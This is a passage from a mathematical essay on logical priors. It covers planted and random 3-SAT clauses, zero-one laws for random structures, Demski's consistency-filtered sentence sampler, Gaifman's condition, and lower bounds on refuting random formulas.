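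True clauses become less informative as the agent learns, whereas blind clauses become more so. Suppose again that the eight clauses on three atoms would exclude shares q₁, …, q₈ of the remaining worlds. From the agent's point of view, a random true clause is clause i with probability r_i = (1 − q_i)/7. Its expected information is

sum over i of r_i × log₂(1/(7r_i)) = H(r) − log₂ 7,

where H(r), the entropy of the eight probabilities, is at most log₂ 8. So a true clause carries at most log₂(8/7) bits on average. In the earlier example, where x, y and z each have probability 0.9, a true clause carries 0.13 bits on average and a blind one 0.29.

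The agent needs n bits to identify the world. If each clause gave it 0.19 bits, it would need 5.19 clauses per atom, which is also the density above which the first-moment bound shows that blind formulas are almost certainly unsatisfiable. True clauses give less than 0.19 bits on average, so the agent needs more than 5.19 per atom.

Some atoms remain open for a long time. The agent cannot be certain of p if flipping p's truth value in the true world violates no clause. A flip violates a clause only if p's literal is the only true one in it. A random true 3-clause contains p with probability 3/n, and p's literal is the only true one in one of the seven possible sign patterns. The expected number of clauses that prevent the flip is therefore 3α/7, and at least a fraction e^(−3α/7) of the atoms is still open. This fraction is 16% at density 4.267 and 1.4% at density 10. With a million atoms,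 some are likely to remain open until about density 32.

The agent can still have strong beliefs about these atoms, because each literal in a planted formula of 3-clauses is true with probability 4/7. If the agent considers only the signs of p, each plain occurrence multiplies the odds that p is true by (4/7)/(3/7) = 4/3, and each negated occurrence divides them by 4/3. If p has ten more plain occurrences than negated ones, the odds are (4/3)^10, or about 18 to 1.

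The simplest way to guess the world is to give each atom its more common sign. At density α, an atom occurs about 3α times, and the true sign leads by 3α/7 on average, with a standard deviation of about √(3α). A normal approximation gives these success rates:

| True 3-clauses per atom | Atoms guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 4.267 | 70% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The agent's full posterior is at least as accurate, because it also takes into account which atoms occur together.

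An agent can also use lopsided signs to check whether someone selected its clauses for being true. At density 1, the squared difference between an atom's plain and negated occurrences averages 3 for clauses chosen without regard to truth and 3.18 for clauses selected for being true. With 10,000 atoms, the gap between these averages is about four standard deviations.

For long clauses, the two kinds of formula are much more alike. Suppose we draw a blind formula F and then one of its Z(F) satisfying worlds. This pair is E[Z]/Z(F) times as likely as it is under planting, where E[Z] is the average number of satisfying worlds. If Z(F) is at least E[Z]/L, an event with probability ε under planting has probability at most Lε under blind drawing. Wang and colleagues show that for long clauses L grows very slowly over most of the satisfiable range, so they can prove that an event is extremely rare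 in planted formulas and transfer the result to blind ones.

### How the facts were chosen

An agent that learns about an existing world faces true clauses. It will not see a contradiction at density 4.267, and its evidence will gradually identify the world. An agent that watches the early draws of its own sampler faces blind ones, since the filter has not yet rejected anything. A third possibility is that the agent draws a clause blindly and then finds out whether it is true. With probability 1/8 the clause is false, which settles all three atoms and carries 3 bits. The average for a first question is

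7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits,

almost three times as much as a random true clause carries.

Even when every reported clause is true, the right conclusion depends on how the source chose the clauses. The table gives the correct probability of x after the agent learns its first clause, x ∨ y ∨ z, under three rules for choosing clauses.

| How the source chooses its clause | Probability of x |
|---|---|
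| uniformly from all true clauses | 4/7 |
| takes a random true literal and adds two random literals on other atoms | 2/3 |
| uniformly from clauses with at least one true and one false literal | 1/2 |

Under the second rule, a world is more likely to produce the clause if it makes more of the clause's literals true. The world where x, y and z are all true has weight 3, each world with two true atoms has weight 2, and each with one has weight 1. The worlds where x is true have 8 of the total weight of 12, so x has probability 2/3. An agent that conditions only on the clause being true would assign x 4/7, which is too low.

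Under the third rule, a clause excludes the worlds where its three atoms are all true or all false. It then carries log₂(8/6), or about 0.42 bits, but leaves the probability of every atom at 1/2. More clauses of this kind never identify the true world, because the opposite world, with every atom flipped, always satisfies them too. Even after learning all of them, the agent would be left with two opposite worlds, and learning the value of a single atom would then settle the rest.

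The same issue arises when an agent watches its own sampler. Take the pool with p, q, their negations and all four 2-clauses, equally weighted. If the agent learns only that p ∨ q is true in the finished world, the three remaining worlds are equally likely and p has probability 2/3. If it learns that p ∨ q was the first sentence the sampler drew, the earlier table for this pool gives p a probability of 4/14 + 5/14 = 9/14, or about 0.64. The probabilities differ because p ∨ q can also be true in the finished world when the sampler drew p or q first.

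## Sampling first-order worlds and first-order sentences

In propositional logic, the claim that a thousand objects all have a property P is a conjunction of a thousand atoms, and the uniform prior gives it probability 2^(−1000). An agent may also want to consider "everything is P" without knowing how many objects there are. First-order logic expresses such claims with the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there exists an x"). For example, ∀x∃y E(x, y) means that every object x stands in the relation E to some object y, which can differ for each x.

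The simplest way to draw a first-order world at random is to take n objects, numbered 1 to n, and toss a fair coin for every possible fact about them. The result is a finite structure. One property requires n tosses, and a relation between two objects requires n². If the relation is symmetric and no object is related to itself, the structure is a graph, with the objects as vertices and an edge between each related pair. A graph with 20 vertices requires 190 tosses, one for each pair of vertices. All structures of the same size are equally likely, so the probability of a sentence is the share of structures of that size in which it is true.

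### The zero-one law

The sentence "every vertex has a neighbour" is false when all n − 1 coins for some vertex come up "no edge". For a given vertex, this has probability 1/2^(n−1). There are n vertices, so the sentence is false with probability at most n/2^(n−1). For n = 20, this is 20/2^19, or about one in 26,000.

All other first-order sentences about graphs also become almost certainly true or almost certainly false as n grows. Glebskii, Kogan, Liogon'kii and Talanov proved this zero-one law in 1969, and Fagin proved it independently in *Probabilities on Finite Models* (1976). The law applies to any language with finitely many properties and relations but no names or functions. Fagin also showed that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 at least as fast as some geometric sequence.

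The proof uses sentences called extension axioms. For graphs, each one says that for any m different vertices, and a fixed choice of which of them to join, some other vertex is joined to exactly those. Once we have picked the m vertices, any other vertex fits with probability 2^(−m). There are fewer than n^m ways to pick them, so the axiom fails with probability at most

n^m × (1 − 2^(−m))^(n−m).

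The second factor shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the bound goes to zero for every fixed m. For example, the sentence "any two vertices have a common neighbour" fails with probability at most n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)^(n−2), which is about 0.1% for 50 vertices and three in a billion for 100.

To show that the extension axioms settle every sentence, we compare two countably infinite graphs that satisfy all the axioms. We match any vertex of the first graph with any vertex of the second. We then pick an unmatched vertex of the second graph and match it with a vertex of the first that is joined to the already matched vertices in the same way. An extension axiom guarantees that such a vertex exists. By alternating between the graphs, we can match all their vertices, so the graphs differ only in their labels.

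Every graph that satisfies all the axioms is infinite, and the countably infinite ones are all isomorphic. If some sentence could be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, it would be true in one of these countable graphs and false in another, which is impossible because isomorphic graphs satisfy the same sentences. The axioms therefore form a complete theory, as Gaifman had shown in 1964.

For every sentence φ, either φ or ¬φ follows from finitely many of the axioms. Each of these axioms fails with a probability that goes to zero, so the probability that at least one fails also goes to zero. The probability of φ therefore approaches 1 if φ follows from the axioms and 0 if ¬φ does.

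### The theory of the Rado graph

The only countable graph that satisfies all the extension axioms is the Rado graph. Tossing a coin for each pair among countably many vertices, to decide whether to join them, produces it with probability 1. It can also be built explicitly by numbering the vertices from 0 and joining i to a larger number j if the 2^i digit of j in binary is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so the smaller neighbours of vertex 5 are 0 and 2.

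A sentence has limiting probability 1 exactly when it is true in the Rado graph. This graph contains every finite graph, so the limiting prior assigns probability 1 to the existence of 100 vertices all joined to each other. But in finite random graphs, the expected number of such groups first reaches one at about 3 × 10^16 vertices. An agent considering a random graph with a million vertices should therefore be almost certain that it contains no such group.

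An algorithm can compute a sentence's limiting probability by searching for a proof of the sentence or its negation from the extension axioms, whereas Demski's consistency filter is not computable.

### A prior that is certain of almost everything

The limiting probabilities are coherent, but for sentences without names they put all their weight on a single complete theory. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "1 is related to 2" but is certain about every general claim before seeing any evidence.

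Under this prior, general laws are also very likely to have exceptions, because each law depends on many fair coin tosses. "Everything is P" has probability 2^(−n). A relation R is transitive if R(x, y) and R(y, z) always imply R(x, z). Three given objects violate this in a given order with probability 1/8. Since 300 objects can be split into 100 separate triples, R is transitive on them with probability at most (7/8)^100, or about two in a million.

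Some sentences are true only in infinite structures. An example is the conjunction of "R is transitive", "nothing is related by R to itself", and "everything is related by R to something". Uniform sampling of finite structures gives this sentence probability 0 at every size, so the agent can never condition on it.

Fagin also considers a uniform choice that counts structures as one if they differ only in how their objects are numbered, and the bias remains. If the language has at least one relation, the limits are the same and the probabilities still approach them geometrically fast. If the language has only a single property P, there are n + 1 such structures, one for each possible number of objects with P, so "everything is P" has probability 1/(n + 1). For 20 objects this is 1/21 instead of about one in a million, but it still goes to zero as n grows.

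Fagin describes an unequal weighting of structures under which every sentence has a limiting probability, and that probability is positive for "everything is related to everything".

### Functions, names and sparse graphs

The zero-one law fails if the language has a function symbol F. Suppose each object x gets a value F(x) drawn uniformly from the n objects. The probability that no object is its own value is (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e. The probability of the sentence "some x has F(x) = x" therefore tends to 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. A name alone also breaks the law, since P(c) has probability 1/2 if c names a random object. Fagin left open whether limits always exist when the language has functions. Lynch proved in 1985 that they do for functions of one variable.

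A designer might also want fewer relations than fair coins produce. Suppose each pair of vertices has an edge with probability n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Four given vertices are all joined to each other if six edges are present, so the expected number of such groups is about

n⁴/24 × n^(−6α) = n^(4−6α)/24.

With a million vertices, the expected number of groups is about 10 for α = 0.6 and 0.003 for α = 0.7. As n grows, the probability that a group exists tends to 1 if α is below 2/3 and to 0 if α is above it. At exactly 2/3, the expected number tends to 1/24, and the probability tends to 1 − e^(−1/24), or about 4%.

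Shelah and Spencer proved that the zero-one law holds whenever α is irrational. A rough explanation is that a pattern with v vertices and e edges appears about n^(v−αe) times. The exponent can be zero only if α = v/e, which is rational, so for irrational α every fixed pattern becomes either very common or very rare.

These thresholds concern fixed sentences in random structures, whereas the satisfiability threshold concerns random sentences, but both make a prior sensitive to a small design choice. Moving α from just below 2/3 to just above it switches the agent from certainty that some four objects are all related to one another to certainty that no four are.

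### The random-worlds method

Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, use a uniform prior over structures for an agent that already knows a good deal. Their random-worlds method takes all structures of size N in which the agent's knowledge is true and finds the share in which a query is also true. The agent's degree of belief in the query is the limit of this share as N grows. They argue that treating worlds as equally likely is reasonable because the method conditions on everything the agent knows. In their view, the well-known paradoxes of this principle arise in infinite or continuous spaces, which they avoid by starting from finite domains.

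Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, give the example of a doctor who knows that:

- every patient with hepatitis has jaundice;
- about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis;
- about 25% of patients have blue eyes;
- Eric is a child with jaundice.

The doctor's probability that Eric has hepatitis tends to 0.8, because nothing relevant distinguishes Eric from other jaundiced patients, and being a child makes no difference. Eye colour and hepatitis turn out to be independent, so the probability that Eric has both blue eyes and hepatitis is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The word "about" is needed because exactly 80% would imply that the number of jaundiced patients is a multiple of five.

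If the language has only names and properties of single objects, the agent can often find these probabilities by maximising entropy. With two properties, P and Q, there are four kinds of object. Suppose the agent knows that about 30% of objects have at least one of the two properties. With 1,000 objects, these 300 could be split evenly among "only P", "only Q" and "both", or split 200, 50 and 50. About 10^30 times as many structures have the even split as the uneven one. Nearly all structures therefore have a split close to even, and a randomly named object has P with probability 0.2.

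When the language includes a relation between two objects, the limit may not exist. In an example from Fagin, the agent learns that a relation pairs off the objects, with at most one left over. "No object is left over" then has probability 1 for every even N and 0 for every odd N. Averaging over N would give 1/2 here, but *Asymptotic conditional probabilities* (Grove, Halpern and Koller, 1996) proves that other examples have no limit under any reasonable definition.

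Even when a limit exists, no algorithm can always find it. Relations can put the N objects in order and describe the first N steps of a computer program. If the agent knows that they do, "the program has halted" is true in every large enough structure if the program ever halts, and false in every structure if it doesn't. The limit is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so computing such limits would solve the halting problem. Grove and colleagues show that deciding whether a limit exists, or whether it lies in a given interval, is harder still. For languages with only properties and names, an algorithm can compute the limit for any first-order condition that can hold in arbitrarily large structures.

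The method can use a general law that the agent already knows. If the agent knows that everything is P, the method divides by the share of structures where this is true, 2^(−N), before taking the limit. But if the agent knows only that 1,000 particular objects are P, the law has probability 2^(−(N−1000)), which still tends to zero.

### Universal laws in a sentence sampler

Demski's sampler gives every consistent sentence a prior probability at least as high as the chance that the grammar produces it in one draw. If the grammar produces the general law "everything is P" once in a million draws, the law has a prior probability of at least one in a million, however many objects there are. Uniform sampling gives the law a lower probability than that with only 20 objects. Demski's sampler also gives positive probability to sentences that are true only in infinite structures.

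The pool of sentences must include the universal law itself. If the sampler draws only sentences about named objects, with sign-flip symmetry, the first n names all have P with probability 2^(−n), as with fair coin tosses. In an example from Hutter and colleagues, such an agent is certain that some raven is not black, however many black ravens it sees. They conclude that a prior must take quantified sentences into account even if the agent cares only about the colour of the next raven.

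A sampler that stops early could complete its theory with the random-worlds method, which would be a first-order version of the mixed scheme from the MIRI workshop. If the sampler has kept "everything is P", every structure the method counts satisfies that sentence. But the kept sentences may be true together only in infinite structures, or the limiting shares may not exist. The scheme is safer in a language with only properties and names, as long as the kept sentences allow arbitrarily large domains.

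### Gaifman's condition

A coherent prior can never make a universal claim more probable than a conjunction of its instances, but it can make the claim less probable than all its instances together. Gaifman's condition rules this out. If t₁, t₂, … are all the names in the language, including compound ones such as "2 + 3", it requires

P(∀x φ(x)) = limit as n grows of P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)).

The condition fails if the prior gives weight to worlds where every named object satisfies φ but some unnamed object does not. Hutter and colleagues describe such a world. It contains the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and extra objects that no numeral names. A property B is true of everything except one of the extra objects. An agent could check B for every numeral and never find the exception.

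The samplers give different results:

| Sampler | Names in the language | "Everything is P" | Gaifman's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform structures, in the limit | one for every object | probability 0 | holds |
| Uniform structures, in the limit | one | probability 0 | fails |
| Demski's sampler | infinitely many, with no axioms about them | positive | holds |
| Demski's sampler, started from the Peano axioms | numerals | positive | fails |

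In the first row, the limiting prior amounts to tossing a coin for each fact about objects 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every object has a name, so every exception to a universal claim has one too. If the language has only one name, c, then P(c) has probability 1/2, while the claim that P holds for every object has probability 0.

For the third row, suppose the grammar includes "=" and produces sentences of finite average length. The condition then follows because every existential sentence the sampler keeps eventually gets a named example:

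1. Suppose the sampler has kept ∃x φ(x). It has kept only finitely many sentences, so some name c appears in none of them.
2. Let W be the sentence ∃x(x = c ∧ φ(x)), which says that c is an example. If W is the first later draw that mentions c, the filter keeps it, because the kept sentences imply that an example exists and place no restriction on c.
3. Let q be the probability that the grammar picks c when it needs a name. W mentions c once, so its weight is Kq, where K does not depend on c. A random sentence mentions c with probability at most Lq, where L is the average number of names in a sentence. So W comes up before any other sentence about c with probability at least K/L.
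4. If another sentence about c comes up first, pick a new unused name and try again. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least K/L, so one of them eventually succeeds with probability 1.

If "everything is P" is false in the finished world, then some named object lacks P. So as n grows, the probability that the first n named objects all have P falls to the probability that everything is P. The same argument works for any φ.

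In arithmetic the argument fails at step 1, because the axioms restrict every numeral. For example, the Peano axioms prove each instance of the sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms", so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms do not prove the whole sentence, so the sampler gives its negation positive probability. In the worlds where the negation is true, no numeral names the code of the supposed proof.

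In arithmetic, a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence. The axioms prove or refute every sentence without quantifiers. If all instances of a universal claim have probability 1, the condition gives the claim probability 1 too, and an existential claim is at least as probable as any of its instances. Applying these two rules one quantifier at a time covers every true sentence. No program's estimates can converge to such a prior, but a program can approximate Demski's prior.

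### Hutter and colleagues' prior

Hutter and colleagues start from requirements for a prior over sentences. It should agree with the probabilities the agent already has, reduce to ordinary deduction when those are all 0 or 1, and let the agent become confident in universal laws from their instances. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals.

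They turn the last aim into two requirements. The first is Gaifman's condition. The second is that a sentence must have positive probability if it is true in some "separating" world. In such a world, if two properties or functions expressible in the language differ, they differ on at least one named object, so any law with exceptions has a named exception.

A stronger version, which requires positive probability for every consistent sentence, can conflict with Gaifman's condition. If a is the only name, "a has P but something else does not" is consistent, but the object without P has no name, so Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability zero. Gaifman and Snir (1982) called priors that meet the stronger requirement non-dogmatic.

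To see why both requirements matter, suppose the agent has learned the first n instances of a law. The law implies them, so its new probability is

P(∀x φ(x)) / P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)).

If the numerator is positive and Gaifman's condition holds, the denominator approaches the numerator, so the ratio approaches 1. Hutter and colleagues also prove the converse, that a prior must meet both requirements if it can confirm every universal law that is true in some separating world.

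Their construction lists all sentences that are true in some separating world as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on. For each χ_i, it picks one separating world where χ_i is true and gives that world weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights add up to 1 because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). The thousandth sentence, for example, gets a probability of at least 1/1,001,000. All the weight is on separating worlds, so Gaifman's condition holds.

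This proves that a suitable prior exists, but this particular prior would be a strange starting point for an agent. Half the weight is on a single world, and 10/11 of the weight is on the first ten choices. The agent's early beliefs about every subject would depend on which worlds the designer happened to pick and the order in which they were listed.

Hutter and colleagues also show that a prior meets the second requirement exactly when it is a mixture that gives positive weight to a component for each χ_i, where component i assigns χ_i probability 1. Each component can spread its probability over many worlds. If we group the runs of Demski's sampler by the first sentence they keep, the groups form such a mixture. Each group assigns its first sentence probability 1, and later draws determine everything that sentence leaves open.

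Hutter and colleagues add what the agent already knows by choosing, among the probabilities consistent with that knowledge, those that differ least from the prior in relative entropy. Suppose the prior gives φ probability 0.2 and the agent's information implies 0.6. The method triples the weight of every world where φ is true and halves the weight of the others. If the agent is certain of φ, this is ordinary conditioning. No algorithm can carry out the full construction, because it requires knowing which sentences are true in some separating world.

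## When consistency can only be checked in part

The samplers described so far discard every sentence that contradicts the ones already kept. No program can do this in first-order logic, and in propositional logic it may take exponential time. A real sampler has to stop searching for a contradiction at some point and keep the sentence if it has found none.

### Demski's approximation

Demski gives a program that estimates the prior probability of a sentence A from many runs of the sampler. A number t, which starts at 1, limits the search for contradictions.

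1. Start a run with no kept sentences.
2. Draw a sentence and add it to the kept ones.
3. Search for a contradiction among the kept sentences for time t. If the search finds one, remove the newest sentence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run has kept A or ¬A, and record which.
5. Raise t by 1 and start a new run.

The estimate is the share of runs that kept A, and it converges to P(A). Suppose the ideal sampler receives the same draws as one of the runs. It settles A after finitely many draws, and by then it has rejected finitely many sentences. Each rejection is due to a contradiction that has a finite proof, so with a large enough t the program would have rejected the same sentences. The chance that a run differs from the ideal sampler therefore tends to zero as t grows, and the early runs become a vanishing share of the total.

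The printed program needs two repairs. It ends a run as soon as it draws A or ¬A, even if the search has just removed that sentence. Taken literally, it would converge to G(A)/(G(A) + G(¬A)), which is 1/2 for p in the five-sentence pool instead of 67/120. (Demski's text makes clear that the run should end only when the theory includes A or ¬A.)

A run can also go on forever if the kept sentences contain a contradiction that takes longer than t to find, but the search does find that A and ¬A each contradict them. The program then removes both A and ¬A whenever it draws them. Abandoning a run after some number of draws that grows with t would solve this.

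No program can determine how close the estimate is. A refutable sentence has probability 0 and a consistent one has probability at least G(A), so an algorithm that could compute P(A) to within G(A)/3 could decide whether A is consistent, which no algorithm can do for all first-order sentences.

### Computable priors and arithmetic

Other priors have the same problem. Suppose a coherent prior P gives the Peano axioms probability 1, and some program can compute every P(S) to within 1/3. We can then write a program D that refers to its own code and estimates the probability of the sentence "D outputs 0". D outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

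D always halts, so the axioms prove what it outputs. If D outputs 1, the axioms refute "D outputs 0", so the true probability of that sentence is 0 and the estimate is at most 1/3. But D outputs 1 only when the estimate is above 1/2. If D outputs 0, the true probability is 1 and the estimate is at least 2/3, which would have made D output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such prior exists.

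Estimates that only converge avoid this argument, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a limit on them too. A Π₁ statement, such as "this program never halts", says that every number passes some mechanical check. A Π₂ statement, such as "this program halts on every input", says that for every x, some y passes a mechanical check together with x. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a computable distribution converges to probability 1 on true Π₁ statements and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ statements.

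The following argument shows how this happens when the limit is coherent. Choose a small ε, and let S be the statement "D halts on every input", where D is a program defined as follows. On input n, D searches for a time t ≥ n at which P_t(S), the estimate for S at time t, is below ε, and halts when it finds one.

If S were false, D would run forever on some input. "D never halts on this input" would then be a true Π₁ statement with limiting probability 1. It implies ¬S, so the estimates for S would converge to 0. But then they would stay below ε from some time on, and D would halt on every input, which is a contradiction. So S is true, and D finds arbitrarily late times at which the estimate for S is below ε. The limit of the estimates is therefore at most ε.

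Demski's prior does not meet the condition on Π₁ statements. When it starts from the Peano axioms, its probabilities for some true Π₁ statements, including the consistency of those axioms, remain strictly between 0 and 1. In exchange, it never gives a true sentence a probability below that sentence's own weight.

### How long a contradiction can stay hidden

Checking whether random clauses are consistent can take too long. The standard way to refute a set of clauses is resolution, which derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x. A refutation is a series of such steps that ends in the empty clause. Davis–Putnam programs, which try values for one atom after another and backtrack when a clause becomes false, implicitly produce resolution refutations. If every refutation of a set of clauses is long, these programs therefore take a long time to refute it.

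Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed density above the threshold, every resolution refutation of random 3-clauses almost surely has at least 2^(κn) steps, where κ > 0 depends on the density. The same holds for longer clauses.

Counting atoms shows why the contradiction is hard to see. Suppose every subset of some set of clauses contains at least as many different atoms as clauses. By Hall's theorem, we can assign each clause its own atom and set that atom to make the clause true, so the whole set is consistent.

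At density α, the average number of sets of s clauses that contain at most s atoms between them is at most

(αn choose s) × (n choose s) × (s/n)^(3s) ≤ (e²αs/n)^s.

At density 4.3, this is at most (1/2)^s for every s up to n/64, and the sum over these sizes goes to zero as n grows. With a million atoms, any contradiction almost certainly involves more than 15,000 clauses at this density, and more than 670 at density 100. A filter that compares at most 600 clauses at a time would therefore keep all of the first 100 million draws, although the draws are jointly inconsistent from about draw 4.27 million.

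The refutations get shorter as the density rises, but slowly. Beame, Karp and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas* that at density Δ the shortest resolution refutation of random 3-clauses has at least 2^Ω(n/Δ^(4+ε)) steps for any ε > 0. They also showed that a simple program finds a refutation in time 2^O(n/Δ). The program tries every combination of values for the first 5n/Δ atoms. Each combination turns enough 3-clauses into 2-clauses that the 2-clauses contradict each other, which a fast algorithm can detect. With 1,000 atoms and density 100, the program tries 2^50 combinations for 50 atoms instead of 2^1000 for all of them.

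The length of refutations is closely related to the sudden freezing of atoms. In *Phase transitions and all that*, Istrate considers the literals that follow from some satisfiable part of a formula. For random 3-clauses, the share of these literals jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold, and Istrate traces the jump and the exponential refutations to common causes. For 2-clauses, the share grows continuously from zero. Istrate proves that whenever the share grows continuously, refutations are shorter than 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

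### What a sampler does with a hidden contradiction

The weakest useful filter for 3-clauses compares only clauses on the same three atoms. Of the eight possible clauses on those atoms, it rejects the last one sampled and keeps the other seven. Each clause therefore has probability 7/8, and clauses on different sets of three atoms are independent. The earlier agent that multiplies clause probabilities has exactly these beliefs.

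Suppose the sampler has kept 10n random 3-clauses with a hidden contradiction and goes on to draw literals. It now rejects a literal only if that literal and the literals already kept make a kept clause false. If it kept a literal for every atom, those literals would describe a world in which all the clauses are true. The contradiction rules out such a world, so the filter must reject both p and ¬p for at least one atom p.

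At density 10, whatever values we give the unsettled atoms, the resulting world violates at least about 0.22n clauses, and each of these must contain an unsettled atom. An atom occurs in 30 clauses on average, and the most common atoms occur in somewhat more, so at least about half a percent of the atoms remain unsettled. For each unsettled atom p, the probabilities of p and ¬p add up to less than 1, because in some runs the sampler keeps neither.

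### When refutation becomes efficient

Some other methods do better than resolution. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) defines a refutation algorithm as one that answers "unsatisfiable" or "fail", rarely fails, and never calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The last condition prevents the algorithm from answering "unsatisfiable" whenever the density is high. A sampler's filter needs the same guarantee to ensure that it never discards a consistent sentence.

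In 2001, Goerdt and Krivelevich introduced methods that use the eigenvalues of matrices built from the clauses. Friedman and Goerdt soon reduced the number of 3-clauses needed for efficient refutation to n^(3/2+ε). The table shows the known rates for a million atoms, ignoring constants and small factors.

| 3-clauses drawn | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 4.27 million | the clauses become contradictory (predicted) |
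| 1 billion, or n^(3/2) | eigenvalue methods refute them in polynomial time |
| 70 billion, or n²/ln n | Davis–Putnam programs do too |

Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, showed that an algorithm can refute formulas with fewer clauses if it has more time. For any δ between 0 and 1, it needs a density of about n^((k/2−1)(1−δ)) and time of about exp(n^δ). With a million atoms and δ = 1/2, refuting 3-clauses at a density of about 32 takes roughly e^1000 steps, which is far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 of a complete search but still infeasible. These algorithms also prove that every world violates a substantial share of the clauses, which is slightly more than refutation requires. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm can do this with far fewer than n^(k/2) clauses, and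 that researchers conjecture none exists.

Feige conjectured in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random 3-clauses at any large constant density. *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT* (Vyas, 2018) has the best result at constant density, which leaves the conjecture open. It shows that a known algorithm decides random k-clauses at any density in time 2^(n(1 − Ω(log k)/k)). This is faster than the best known bound for arbitrary k-clauses but still exponential.

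Lower bounds for particular proof systems support the conjecture. *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs is Hard* (2025) describes random formulas as candidates for being hard in every proof system. The latest result, in Conneryd's *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026), covers clauses whose length k grows with n, but no faster than log n, at density 2^k, only about 1.44 times the threshold. Conneryd first considers algebraic refutations, which turn each clause into a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. For example, p ∨ q ∨ ¬r becomes (1 − p)(1 − q)r. A refutation combines these polynomials until it derives the constant 1.

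Conneryd proves that every such refutation needs a polynomial of degree greater than n/2 − 4n/√k. The formulas therefore have no polynomial-size refutations in a system whose lines are shallow circuits that can also count modulo a prime. The paper also shows that a degree slightly below n/2 is enough to refute the formulas, so the same method cannot extend the result to deeper circuits.

### Finding a satisfying world

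A more cautious filter would keep a sentence only after finding a world in which all the kept sentences are true. It would never keep a contradiction, but it would reject many consistent sentences. For long clauses of k literals, the best algorithm with a proven guarantee, Coja-Oghlan's Fix, finds satisfying worlds up to a density of about 2^k ln k/k, but such worlds exist up to about 2^k ln 2. At k = 100, the first density is 6.6% of the second.

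Clustering begins at about the density Fix reaches, which suggests a real barrier. But *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) points out that clustering alone does not prove the problem is hard. Proofs use a related condition called the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, the property means that any two satisfying worlds are either close together or far apart.

A stable algorithm's answer changes only slightly when one clause changes. Suppose we run such an algorithm on a random formula, then replace the clauses one at a time, rerunning it after each change, until none of the original clauses is left. The first and last answers are far apart because the two formulas are independent. Since the answer moves in small steps, at some stage it must be at an intermediate distance from the first one. If no two satisfying worlds of these formulas are at that distance, the algorithm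 must have failed on at least one of them.

For random k-clauses, this argument with pairs of worlds works only at densities of at least half the satisfiability threshold. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (Bresler and Huang, 2021) uses arrangements of many worlds to lower this density to about 4.911 × 2^k ln k/k. Above it, all algorithms that compute their answers with low-degree polynomials in the input fail. These include Fix and belief propagation run for a limited number of rounds.

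The result still allowed such algorithms to succeed with moderate probability. Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, showed that their success probability tends to zero, even for polynomials whose degree grows with n at any rate slower than linear. Researchers often treat degree D as a proxy for a running time of about e^D, so this suggests that the search takes exponential time.

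The overlap gap property is not always a reliable proxy for hardness. Parity constraints, which require an odd or even number of atoms to be true, also have the property, but Gaussian elimination solves them easily. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) adds the example of shortest paths in random graphs, which even low-degree polynomials can find. Huang and Sellke reply that the gap in that example is absent with a probability that shrinks only slowly, whereas for random clauses its absence is exponentially unlikely. This answers the shortest-path example but not the parity constraints. In October 2026, *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* still described it as an open question whether the barrier holds for general polynomial-time algorithms. There is good evidence that it holds for the kinds of algorithm now used on random clauses, but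 a new algebraic method could get past it.

When the pool has sign-flip symmetry, a designer can avoid the difficulty by tossing a coin for each atom and keeping the clauses that are true in the resulting world. This gives the same finished prior as Demski's sampler, without any search. The difficulty returns when the agent learns clauses from elsewhere, because it then has to find the worlds that satisfy them. For k of at least 2^20 and densities up to 2^k/k^16, the same paper gives an algorithm that draws these worlds almost uniformly in time that grows only slightly faster than n². An agent could use such draws to estimate its beliefs.

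### Forbidding only short contradictions

Fallenstein's coin-tossing scheme conditions only on finding no contradiction of length D or less. The coins give every atom a value, so if a clause comes up true while its three literals all come up false, the contradiction takes only a few lines to derive. Even with a small D, the scheme therefore gives probability zero to any contradictory set of 3-clauses, although resolution may need exponentially many steps to refute that set.

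The same is true of any long proof made of short steps. If A and "A implies B" come up true, a D that covers this one step forces B to be true as well. Repeating this for each line shows that every line must be true, so the theorem has probability 1. D thus limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. Most of the computation goes into the conditioning, because the agent has to work out which coin outcomes contain no short contradiction, and the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of sentences. For random clauses, this amounts to finding and counting satisfying worlds.

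### Forbidding only propositional contradictions

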